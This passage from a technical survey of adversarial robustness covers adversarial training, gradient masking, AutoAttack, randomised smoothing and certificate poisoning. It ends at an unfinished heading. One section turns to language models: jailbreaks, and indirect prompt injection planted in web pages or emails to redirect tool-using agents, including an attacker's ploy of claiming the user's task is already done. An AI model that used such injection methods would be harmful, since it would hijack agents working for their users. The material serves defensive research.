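With ordinary training, a network often keeps improving on test images after it has fitted its training images almost perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that with adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images instead peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then fell. Accuracy on attacked training images kept rising because the network was memorising how to resist attacks on those particular images.

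The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network from the peak. Rice and colleagues found that PGD training with early stopping matched nearly all the improvements claimed for newer methods. The RobustBench scores are consistent with this. Rice and colleagues' network has 53.4% robust accuracy and the original TRADES network has 53.1%, although the TRADES network is half as wide. Early stopping requires the defender to attack held-out images regularly during training. In the training recipe that Wu and colleagues adapted, this meant setting aside 1,024 images and running a 40-step PGD attack on them after every epoch.

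Adding training data addresses the cause. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer for 1,000 epochs, without early stopping, on different mixtures of real and generated images. Robust accuracy against 40-step PGD was 56.9% with only the 50,000 real training images, 71.3% with half the images generated, and 73.8% with 90% generated. With no real images, it was only 0.2 points lower than with 90% generated. The gain required 50 million generated images but no new photographs, because the generator had itself been trained on CIFAR-10.

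### Is the loss of clean accuracy unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues used a simple artificial data set in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) to argue that some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training can be inherent in the task.

Each label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y in 95% of examples and −y in the rest. There are also 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. But averaging all of them reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the sign of the average is correct 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore rely on the average.

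An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. Their average becomes −0.03y plus the same small noise, and its sign matches the label only 0.1% of the time. The attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. No classifier can have both 99.9% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy in this example.

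Suppose a classifier has 99% clean accuracy. The two kinds of feature disagree in 5% of clean examples, and in those the weak features are right. Since the classifier is wrong on only 1% of all examples, its predictions can match the strong feature in at most a fifth of the disagreements. After the attack, the two kinds disagree in 95% of examples, and these look just like the clean disagreements, except that now the strong feature is right. The classifier's predictions still match it in at most a fifth of them, so robust accuracy is at most 19%. This limit applies to every classifier with this clean accuracy, however the defender found it, so more training data would not help.

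Real images may not resemble this data set. People classify most CIFAR-10 images correctly both before and after an attack, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists for those images. If a trained network is not both accurate and robust, the reason may be too little data or too small a network.

The evidence from CIFAR-10 favours that explanation. In two RobustBench entries by Gowal and colleagues, from the same 2020 project and with the same 70-layer design, extra training images raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1% and robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%. In the transformer experiments of Wu and colleagues, replacing 90% of the real images with generated ones raised clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4%, and robust accuracy also rose. Plentiful data also changes the effect of the TRADES weight. In the small-network experiment of Zhang and colleagues, raising the weight from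 1 to 5 added 6 points of robust accuracy. With 50 million generated images, raising it from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.4% and left robust accuracy at about 71%.

Combining an accurate network with a robust one can also reduce the loss of clean accuracy. MixedNUTS does this by mixing the two networks' outputs, without further training. Croce and colleagues report that it has 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy is nearly 8 points higher than the leading entry's, and its robust accuracy is less than 1 point lower. The defender has to run both networks on every image.

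The trade-off has become small on CIFAR-10, but the 12.5-point loss on the 50-layer ImageNet network shows that it persists elsewhere, at least for networks of moderate size.

### Attacks outside the training norm

Adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 never changes a colour value by more than 8 steps. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by 127 steps. Rotating the image, bending it slightly or shifting its colours can exceed both limits while looking harmless to a person. The training objective gives no reason to expect robustness to any of these changes.

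According to Talluri, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai et al., 2023) tests 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, which gives 180 scores per model. Average accuracy across attacks has improved over time. But when the attacker can pick the most damaging attack, the models do worse than random guessing, which on ten classes would be right 10% of the time. A classifier can fall below that level because the attacker chooses the attack after seeing which ones fool it, and no choice of attack would change the accuracy of random guessing.

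If a classifier has 70%, 60% and 5% accuracy against three attacks, its 45% average is misleading, because an attacker who always uses the third attack reduces accuracy to 5%. One who picks the most effective attack for each image may reduce it further. The worst-case score also depends heavily on the attack strengths a benchmark allows, since any classifier will fail if the attacker can change the image enough. The result therefore doesn't predict accuracy in a particular deployment, but it does show that a RobustBench score doesn't measure general resistance to evasion.

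Robustness from training on one norm partly carries over to others. Wang reports that scaling up ℓ∞ training improved the best ℓ2 and ℓ1 robust accuracy of ℓ∞-trained networks by about 14 and 13 points, respectively.

Adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy on images altered in ways that no attacker chose. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy synthetic fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, and the three adversarially trained ones 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Adversarial training helps on average across all the kinds of corruption in the same collection, such as blur and noise, but a defender who expects fog should still test for it directly.

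### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Gradient masking occurs when the gradient becomes useless for finding adversarial examples, as it did with the processing step in the earlier example. Attacks that follow the gradient fail even though adversarial examples still exist within the budget, so the measured robust accuracy is too high.

Simply rescaling a network's scores can cause this. Suppose a network scores "stop" 5 points higher than any other class, and the defender multiplies all its scores by 50. The ranking of the classes stays the same for every image, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the gap is now 250, and the probability of each wrong class is around e^−250, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The usual loss and its gradient are then zero, so PGD, which uses the sign of the gradient, leaves the image unchanged and measured robustness goes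 up.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks that fail in different ways. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the usual loss and the other using a ratio. The ratio divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score by the gap between the first- and third-highest scores, so it stays the same when all scores grow by the same factor. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. If Square Attack succeeds on many images where the gradient attacks failed, the gradients were misleading.

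Talluri reports that when Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. Croce and colleagues demonstrate the effect on 50 images, using a network with no particular masking problem. Robust accuracy was 58% under plain PGD, 54% after the first AutoAttack method and 52% after the second.

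RobustBench also accepts only classifiers that have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Croce and colleagues exclude other designs because they often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, but defences with a proof, such as randomised smoothing, are exempt.

Even with these rules, AutoAttack can miss weaknesses. Three RobustBench entries add a component to an existing adversarially trained network, and the measured effect of each component changes under an attack designed for it.

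| Component added | Network alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 leader | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse, on an earlier 70-layer network | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 network | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's hidden activations. The adaptive attack replaces this suppression with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients. The neural ODE block treats part of the network as a physical system that settles towards a stable state. Testers attacked it by generating adversarial examples on the network without the block and then using them on the full network. In all three cases, the addition appears to gain 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack on RobustBench, but under the adaptive attack each network is less robust than it was without the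 addition.

The improvements that came from training have held up much better. TRADES scored 56.6% against PGD in Zhang and colleagues' original experiments and scores 53.1% on RobustBench. Rice and colleagues reported 58%, and their network now scores 53.4%. Both scores fell noticeably but remain far above the 0% of ordinary training. The gains from extra data, generated images and larger networks have also held up. The best known attack on the 2024 leader does no better than AutoAttack. By contrast, three other entries that rely on reshaping representations or smoothing gradients, rather than training against a strong attack, score below 0.3%.

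Even a low score for a defended model can fall further under a stronger attack. Talluri mentions a newer attack by Guo and colleagues that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It targets imbalanced gradients, which occur when one part of the loss dominates and pushes an attack in a poor direction.

TRADES itself can produce masked gradients. Li and colleagues (2025), in work that Talluri summarises, found that this depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the weight on the robustness term. They diagnose the masking with a quantity called the first-order stationarity condition:

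c = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)·g

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the attacked one, and g is the gradient of the loss at x′. The ℓ1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. The first term is the largest rise in loss that any change within the budget could produce if the gradient were the same everywhere, and the second is the part of that rise the attack has already achieved. For the linear classifier in the earlier example, a full step achieves all of it, so c is zero. A large c means that the attack stopped at a point where the gradient still indicated that the loss could rise further. Li and colleagues also found that adding Gaussian noise to the training images reduces the problem.

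Defenders should therefore not choose TRADES settings by PGD accuracy alone. Bartoldson et al. and Wu et al. both train with TRADES but report AutoAttack accuracy for their main results. Wu et al. used only PGD to compare data mixtures, so the exact values in that comparison are less reliable than its 17-point range.

### From pixels to text and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker cannot change a token by 8/255, and inserting a single sentence may completely change the text's meaning. Adversarial training of language models therefore needs a different inner maximisation.

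One option is to attack the model's internal activations. If h(x) is the vector that the early layers compute from a text x, and g is the rest of the model, the defender minimises

E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ],

where y is the response the model ought to give. Since activations are continuous, PGD works almost as it does on images. Sheshadri and colleagues, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), used this method against jailbreaks, which are prompts that persuade a model to answer requests it should refuse. They reported better resistance than training on text attacks gave, with far less computation. The weakness is that the budget has no clear meaning in terms of text. Some activation changes within it correspond to no possible prompt, while a real prompt may produce a change outside it.

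The other option is to train on text attacks generated by a search procedure or another model. Recent work of this kind focuses on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or document that will be read by an agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. The agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still finish the task, because the user's request is legitimate and the document may contain information the agent needs. Refusing to act, which is an adequate defence against a jailbreak, is therefore not enough here.

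*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how to produce the attacks used to train agents. The usual method is to train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the agent carries out the planted instruction. The defender then trains the agent on the successful attacks. With images, training on stronger attacks generally produces a better defence, but the paper reports a case where this fails for agents. On a model with 4 billion weights, an attacker called PISmith succeeded in 68.8% of its training attempts and another, RL-Hammer, in 33.4%. Yet the strongest of three unseen attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the agent trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

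The proposed explanation is that an attacking model that finds one effective trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, earns more reward by rewording it than by looking for another. The defender then trains on thousands of versions of the same attack. PIPETTE breaks successful attacks down into reusable components and rewards the attacking model for successes that the components found so far cannot explain. When it trains the agent, it scores individual tokens as well as the outcome of the whole task, so the agent can learn to disregard the attacker's instruction without learning to abandon the user's task.

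He and colleagues tested three trained models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases, and when not under attack, the models did their tasks about as well as the undefended versions. Adaptive attacks are a much harder test than a fixed list of injections, because the attacker knows the defence and may revise an injection over hundreds of attempts. However, He and colleagues used only attacks that need no gradients, because an agent's tool calls interrupt the gradient. The gains have therefore been shown against only one kind of adaptive attack, and have not yet been tested with anything comparable to AutoAttack.

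A new attack can greatly change how robust a defended model appears. Most gradient attacks on language models search for text that makes the model begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Geisler and colleagues (2025) instead optimised for how harmful the model's actual responses were. According to Talluri, this raised the jailbreak success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%.

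## Randomised smoothing against changed inputs

The ℓ2 radius that randomised smoothing attaches to a prediction comes from a theorem, so it holds even against future attacks, unlike a measured robust accuracy. To compute the radius, the defender has to run the classifier on thousands of noisy copies of the input.

Call the trained network f the base classifier. The defender adds Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to an image x, so that every colour value shifts by its own random amount. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often over all such noisy copies:

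g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + η) = c ).

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 32 × 32 colour image has an ℓ2 norm of about 28, while a typical ℓ2 budget for an attacker is 0.5. The base classifier may well misclassify a single noisy copy, but to change g's output, the attacker has to change the majority vote over all the noisy copies, and a small change to the image barely shifts their distribution.

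### The smoothing theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how far the image can move before the majority might change. Suppose f returns the top class on at least a share p_A of the noisy copies, and any other class on at most a share p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every change δ with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

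Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Since p_B cannot exceed 1 − p_A, a defender who knows only a lower bound p on the top class's share can use the one-sided radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p), for p above 1/2.

The one-sided version is simpler but sometimes certifies a smaller radius than the two-sided formula. If "stop" gets 60% of the votes and no other sign gets more than 10%, the one-sided version gives a radius of 0.25σ, while the two-sided formula gives 0.77σ.

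The proof for two classes considers the worst possible base classifier. The defender knows only that f outputs "stop" on a share p of the copies around x, and needs it to output "stop" on more than half of the copies around x + δ. The worst f outputs "stop" at points that are common around x and rare around x + δ. With Gaussian noise, the ratio of a point's probability densities around x and x + δ depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier with a boundary perpendicular to δ, which outputs "stop" on the near side and something else on the far side.

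For the near side to hold a share p of the copies around x, the boundary has to lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. Moving the image towards it by the length of δ uses up part of that distance, and the share of "stop" answers falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This bound is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.989, a change of length 1 leaves "stop" with at least 61% of the votes, and "stop" can lose its majority only if the change has a length of about 1.15 or more.

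The proof makes no assumptions about f, which can be a network of any size or design. R is also the largest radius that anyone can prove from the vote shares alone, because for any change longer than R, the linear classifier just described has the same vote shares but gives a different answer. A particular network may still be robust well beyond R.

Lecuyer and colleagues had earlier published a guarantee of this kind in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Differential privacy limits how much one record in a database can affect the output of a randomised computation. Their method, PixelDP, applies the same mathematics to pixels instead of records. Its bound is loose, so the smoothed classifier is always more robust than the bound indicates.

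### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most frequent class.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that class.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound p on the true share that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

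Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99,000 of the 100,000 copies "stop". The observed share is 0.99 and the lower bound is about 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so the certified radius is about 1.15. If the classifier labelled only 60,000 copies "stop", the bound would be 0.595 and the radius 0.12.

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If all 100,000 copies are classified as "stop", the lower bound on the probability of "stop" is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. The true radius might be infinite, but the sample cannot show that. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ. Certifying larger changes therefore requires more noise, which hides more of the image.

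The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of overestimating the smoothed classifier's true radius. This chance comes from the defender's random sampling, which the attacker does not control.

A defender who needs only the label can use far fewer copies. The prediction procedure compares the two leading classes and abstains unless a statistical test rules out a tie. With 100 copies split between two classes and a 0.1% error limit, the leading class needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

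An attacker can make the system abstain with a change smaller than the certified radius. In the example with a radius of 1.15, a change of length 1.1 could cut the share of "stop" votes to 54%. The smoothed classifier's answer is still "stop", but 100 noisy copies are almost never enough to confirm such a small majority, so the system abstains. For a car approaching a junction, that may be nearly as bad as a wrong answer.

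Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a consumer GPU, and 15 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Prediction with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. A defender can therefore certify a test set once to learn how robust the classifier usually is, then run only the faster prediction step on live inputs, though those inputs won't get certified radii of their own.

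In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with a calculation. They approximate the network near x by a linear function, work out how Gaussian noise would spread its outputs, fit a simple probability distribution to the result and draw the votes from that distribution. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. However, the theorem requires a confidence bound on the network's own answers, and theirs covers the sampling error in the fitted distribution. They argue theoretically that the certificates remain valid, but these certificates deserve more caution than those from direct sampling, because a linear approximation is most reliable for small changes and smoothing noise is large.

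### Training a base classifier that tolerates noise

The radius is useful only if the base classifier handles noisy images consistently, so Cohen and colleagues train it on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, found that this training alone makes a network harder to attack, and that smoothing without it is ineffective.

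Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, add adversarial training. Their method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier. It searches within an ℓ2 budget for the image x′ that maximises

−log E[ F(x′ + η)_y ],

where F(·)_y is the probability the network gives the correct class y and E is the average over the noise.

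Placing the logarithm outside the average matters. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacks that maximise the average of −log F(x′ + η)_y and found them ineffective. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another. The average probability is 0.45, which gives a loss of 0.80. Averaging the two negative logarithms instead gives 3.5, nearly all of it from the second copy. An attacker can keep raising that average by lowering the correct class's probability on a few copies, without changing the class predicted on most of them.

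In each training step, SmoothAdv draws between one and eight noise vectors for an image and runs PGD, or a similar attack, on the model's average output over the noisy copies. It then adds the same noise vectors to the attacked image and updates the weights using the resulting images. An attack with T steps and m noise vectors takes m(T + 1) pairs of forward and backward passes per image. Ten steps with eight vectors need 88 pairs, compared with one for plain noise training.

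The certification procedure stays the same, so all the improvement comes from a better base classifier. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58%, and to 63% with pretraining and extra unlabelled images. Standard adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because it does not train the classifier to keep a stable majority prediction under noise.

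### Removing the noise first

Retraining is impractical for someone who wants to protect an existing model, so *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) places a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of the unmodified classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier f, including this combination. But the denoisers of the time let through too many errors, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 was only 33%.

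*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models are image generators that learn by removing Gaussian noise of known strength from pictures. During training they receive images of the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, where x is the clean image and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. To match smoothing noise of standard deviation σ, the defender solves σ² = (1 − α)/α for α, multiplies the noisy image by √α and passes it to the diffusion model. When σ is 0.5 on the model's brightness scale, α is 0.8.

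A diffusion model normally generates a picture by removing noise in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues instead run the model once and use its immediate estimate of the clean image. This takes less computation and gave higher accuracy. They suggest that repeated steps destroy information about the original, because each step adds fresh noise and makes the model generate new details. Certifying is still slow. Their CIFAR-10 system processes 825 images per second on a data-centre GPU, so certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes.

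*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) returns to using several denoising steps and guides them towards the input image. It again uses differential privacy to prove robustness, with a fixed total budget for how much the steps may reveal about the input. Using the image twice, with noise of 0.71 each time, takes up as much of the budget as using it once with noise of 0.5.

Single-call denoising produces an image equal to the original plus σ times the error in the denoising model's noise estimate, so the classifier receives images unlike those it learned from, especially at high σ. To address this, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, fine-tune the classifier on the worst cases. They take a random noise vector, adjust it in the direction that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, and train on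 the result.

The certified accuracies on ImageNet show how far these methods have come. The clean accuracy is that of the model used at radius 0.5.

| Base classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (2018), with the looser bound | 33% | 16% | – | – |
| Noise training (2019) | 67% | 49% | 29% | 12% |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 65% | 56% | 37% | 20% |
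| Diffusion denoising (2022) | 83% | 71% | 38% | 13% |
| Diffusion denoising, worst-case fine-tuning (2025) | 79% | 74% | 56% | 29% |

Much of the improvement in 2022 came from stronger models. The classifier has 305 million weights and the diffusion model has 552 million, and both were trained on far more than noisy ImageNet images. SmoothAdv still did better at large radii.

The 2025 figures come from only 100 test images, so the 74% score has a margin of error of about 9 points, and its lead over 71% could be due to chance. The improvement at larger radii is more convincing, because Hedayatnia and colleagues compared three versions of one classifier. At a radius of 1.5, the unmodified classifier had a certified accuracy of 40%. Fine-tuning on randomly noised and denoised images raised it to 49%, and fine-tuning on the worst cases raised it to 56%. The version fine-tuned on the worst cases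 reached 64% at a radius of 1.0.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 and 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at 0.75. These are the best results in the paper's own comparison, but they are lower than the 56% and 54.6% that Hedayatnia and colleagues had reported at the same radii.

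Provable defences still score many points lower in accuracy than empirical ones. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 65.5% after fine-tuning. The leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 85.0% at that budget. The true gap is probably smaller, since certified accuracy can understate robustness and the RobustBench figure can overstate it.

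### Why noise lowers clean accuracy

When Cohen and colleagues raised the noise level σ on ImageNet from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1, clean accuracy fell from 67% to 57% and then to 44%. The same 50-layer architecture reaches 76.5% with ordinary training.

Part of the loss comes from the majority vote itself, which can no longer return a narrow class once there is enough noise. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, and the correct label is "stop" between −1 and 1 and "speed limit" everywhere else. A base classifier that is always right labels 68% of the noisy copies of the input 0 as "stop" when σ is 1, but just under half when σ is 1.5. Since "stop" gets its largest share of the vote at 0, the smoothed classifier with σ = 1.5 outputs "speed limit" for every input, although the base classifier makes no mistakes.

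Gao and colleagues prove that, above a critical noise level, a network trained on noisy copies can no longer fit every labelling of the training set that it could fit without noise. This restriction makes accuracy on the training set a better guide to accuracy on new images. In their experiments, more noise narrowed the gap between the two accuracies but considerably reduced accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

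### Changes to every pixel

When an attacker changes all d colour values of an image by the same amount, the ℓ2 norm of the change is √d times that amount. A certified ℓ2 radius R therefore covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d. A radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to about 2.3/255 per value on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image, and about 0.33/255 on ImageNet, which has 150,528.

The usual ℓ∞ budgets require large ℓ2 radii. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, and the best SmoothAdv networks have a certified accuracy of about 25% at 1.75. The leading adversarially trained network has 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. On ImageNet, a budget of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1. At σ = 1, even 100,000 unanimous votes give a certified radius of only 3.8, so no image could be certified for this budget.

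Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the defender knows only the vote shares, the set of changes that Gaussian smoothing can certify is exactly an ℓ2 ball. A better ℓ∞ guarantee therefore needs a different kind of noise or more knowledge of the network, not just a better analysis of the same votes. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would suit other norms.

"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" argues that high resolution is less of a handicap than it seems, because larger images tolerate more noise. In an image enlarged fourfold in each direction, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large. The certified ℓ2 radius and √d then both grow fourfold, which leaves the equivalent ℓ∞ budget unchanged. In practice, however, researchers use the same noise levels on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, from 0.25 to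 1, and clean accuracy on ImageNet already drops sharply at the upper end. The ℓ∞ guarantee therefore remains weaker for high-resolution images.

### Changes beyond the radius

Patches and rotations usually change an image by far more than the certified radius. Turning a 5 × 5 block of a road-sign image from black to white changes the image by 8.7 in ℓ2 norm, and rotating the sign by a few degrees changes pixel values along every edge. A certificate of radius 1.15 gives no guarantee against either.

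Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, describes derandomised smoothing, which certifies predictions against patches by combining predictions on separate pieces of the image instead of noisy copies. A small patch touches few of the pieces, so it can change few of the predictions being combined.

A large change can also produce a wrong label with a valid certificate. The defender certifies the image that arrives, which may already contain the attacker's change. Suppose the attacker alters an image of a stop sign so much that the network classifies it, and nearly all noisy copies of it, as "speed limit". The procedure then returns that label with a large radius. The certificate is valid because no further small change would alter the label, but the label is wrong. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein demonstrated such attacks in 2020. A large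 certified radius is therefore not evidence that an input is genuine, and if a system trusts inputs more when their radius is larger, an attacker can exploit this by crafting inputs with large radii.

### Poisoning the certificate

The guarantee also depends on the training data. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) designed a clean-label attack that shrinks the certified radius for a chosen class. The attacker changes training images of that class by no more than 0.03 per colour value on CIFAR-10, and chooses the changes by solving two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a network on the poisoned data with a robust training method, and the outer problem is to adjust the poison to minimise that network's average certified radius on the chosen class.

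Earlier poisoning methods do not achieve this. Poison that the team optimised against ordinary training reduced accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 class from 92.7% to 0.4% when the victim also used ordinary training, but only from 88.8% to 88.4% when the victim trained with noise. The new attack includes the victim's noise training in its inner problem, and it worked against all three training methods in the experiments. These are the results for the class "ship" at σ = 0.25, with the radius counted as zero for images the classifier got wrong or abstained on. MACER is a method that trains directly for a larger radius.

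| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Share certified at any radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 0.52 | 0.06 | 86% → 27% |
| MACER | 0.59 | 0.38 | 84% → 72% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.50 | 0.27 | 79% → 56% |

The poison reduced the classifier's actual robustness as well as its certified robustness. After the classifier was trained with noise on poisoned data, PGD could fool its smoothed version on ship images with an average change of 0.13, compared with 1.75 before poisoning. Poison made for one training method also worked against the others.

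The certificates on the poisoned model are still valid, but their radii are much smaller. A defender with clean held-out images can therefore detect the damage by certifying each class separately. Averaging over all ten classes would hide most of it, because the average radius would fall by less than 0.05 if the other nine classes kept their radii.

The attacker probably needs to control much of the class's training data. For linear classifiers, Mehra and colleagues show that changing half of these points has the same effect as changing all of them by half as much. They did not test the attack on ImageNet, where solving its nested optimisation problems would take too much computation. Adding noise to inputs at deployment cannot undo a change to the training set, so some defenders apply smoothing to the training data instead.

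### Smoothing text

Gaussian noise cannot be added to a word. A majority vote also needs a fixed list of possible answers, such as "refuse" and "comply", because two freely written replies will rarely match. A proof for a language model therefore usually concerns a classification of the input or of the reply.

Noise can be added to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. The theorem then applies unchanged, with the rest of the model as the function f. It guarantees the same answer as long as the change to the vectors is shorter than R. This covers replacing a word with a synonym if the two embeddings are close enough, but not inserting a sentence, which changes the number of vectors. As with adversarial training on activations, the budget doesn't clearly correspond to a limit on what an attacker can write.

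A defender can instead randomise the text, for example by deleting each word with probability 0.9 and taking a majority vote over the model's answers on many shortened copies. The Gaussian theorem no longer applies, but a simple counting argument replaces it. If the attacker inserts k words, all of them disappear from a share 0.9^k of the copies, and those copies look exactly like shortened copies of the original text. An answer that had a share p of the votes on the original text therefore keeps at least 0.9^k × p, and it is guaranteed to stay the same while this exceeds one half.

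Even with unanimous votes, that allows at most six inserted words. For an injected instruction of 20 words, the guaranteed share is 12%. Deleting more words would extend the proof, but the model already sees only a tenth of the text. That might be enough to recognise the topic of an article, but probably not to follow a request.

Li uses a third approach, for a language model that detects network intrusions. Software converts tables of numbers describing network traffic, such as packet sizes and counts, into a prompt. Li adds Gaussian noise to the numbers before this conversion, so the conversion and the language model together form the base classifier and the ordinary theorem applies. Li adds noise only to the 14 to 27 features that an attacker can set directly. With noise on every feature, the classifier abstained on up to 68% of inputs, compared with 8% for the restricted noise on the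 same data set.

An ℓ∞ guarantee is much easier to obtain with so few features than it is for images. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on 14 features requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.19. On two of three data sets, 55% to 100% of test inputs were correctly classified with a radius large enough for this budget. The models, which have about 8 billion weights, needed noise training, as image classifiers do. Without it, their certified accuracy on those data sets was between 14% and 57%. On the third data set, the standard training recipe failed, and the two models reached certified accuracies of 76% and 69% only after Li trained them on more noisy copies.

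Each vote requires a run of the language model, so Li uses 200 noisy copies instead of 100,000. Even a unanimous vote then certifies a radius of at most 1.8σ, or 0.46 at σ = 0.25. Li also considers an attacker who can change each of 14 features by up to 0.15. Certifying an input against that attacker would require a radius of 0.56, which no input could get at that noise level.

The proof covers small numerical changes to the chosen features but not free editing of the prompt. Several of these features are flags with a value of 0 or 1, which the attacker can switch at will. Switching one flag is a change of length 1, which is larger than the median certified radii in Li's experiments (about 0.45 to 0.96).

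## Smoothing and voting against changed training data

Randomised smoothing of inputs takes the trained network as given. To certify a prediction against poisoning, a defender can treat training and one prediction as a single function that takes the training set and an image to classify, and returns a label. The smoothing argument works for any function, so the defender can randomise the training set instead of the image. The defender changes the training set at random many times, trains a model on each version and returns the most frequent label.

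The certificate gives the amount of training data an attacker could have changed without altering that answer. The defender computes it from the collected data, which may already contain poison. If the clean data differ from the collected data by no more than the certified amount, training on the clean data would have produced the same answer, though that answer can still be wrong.

### Random label flips

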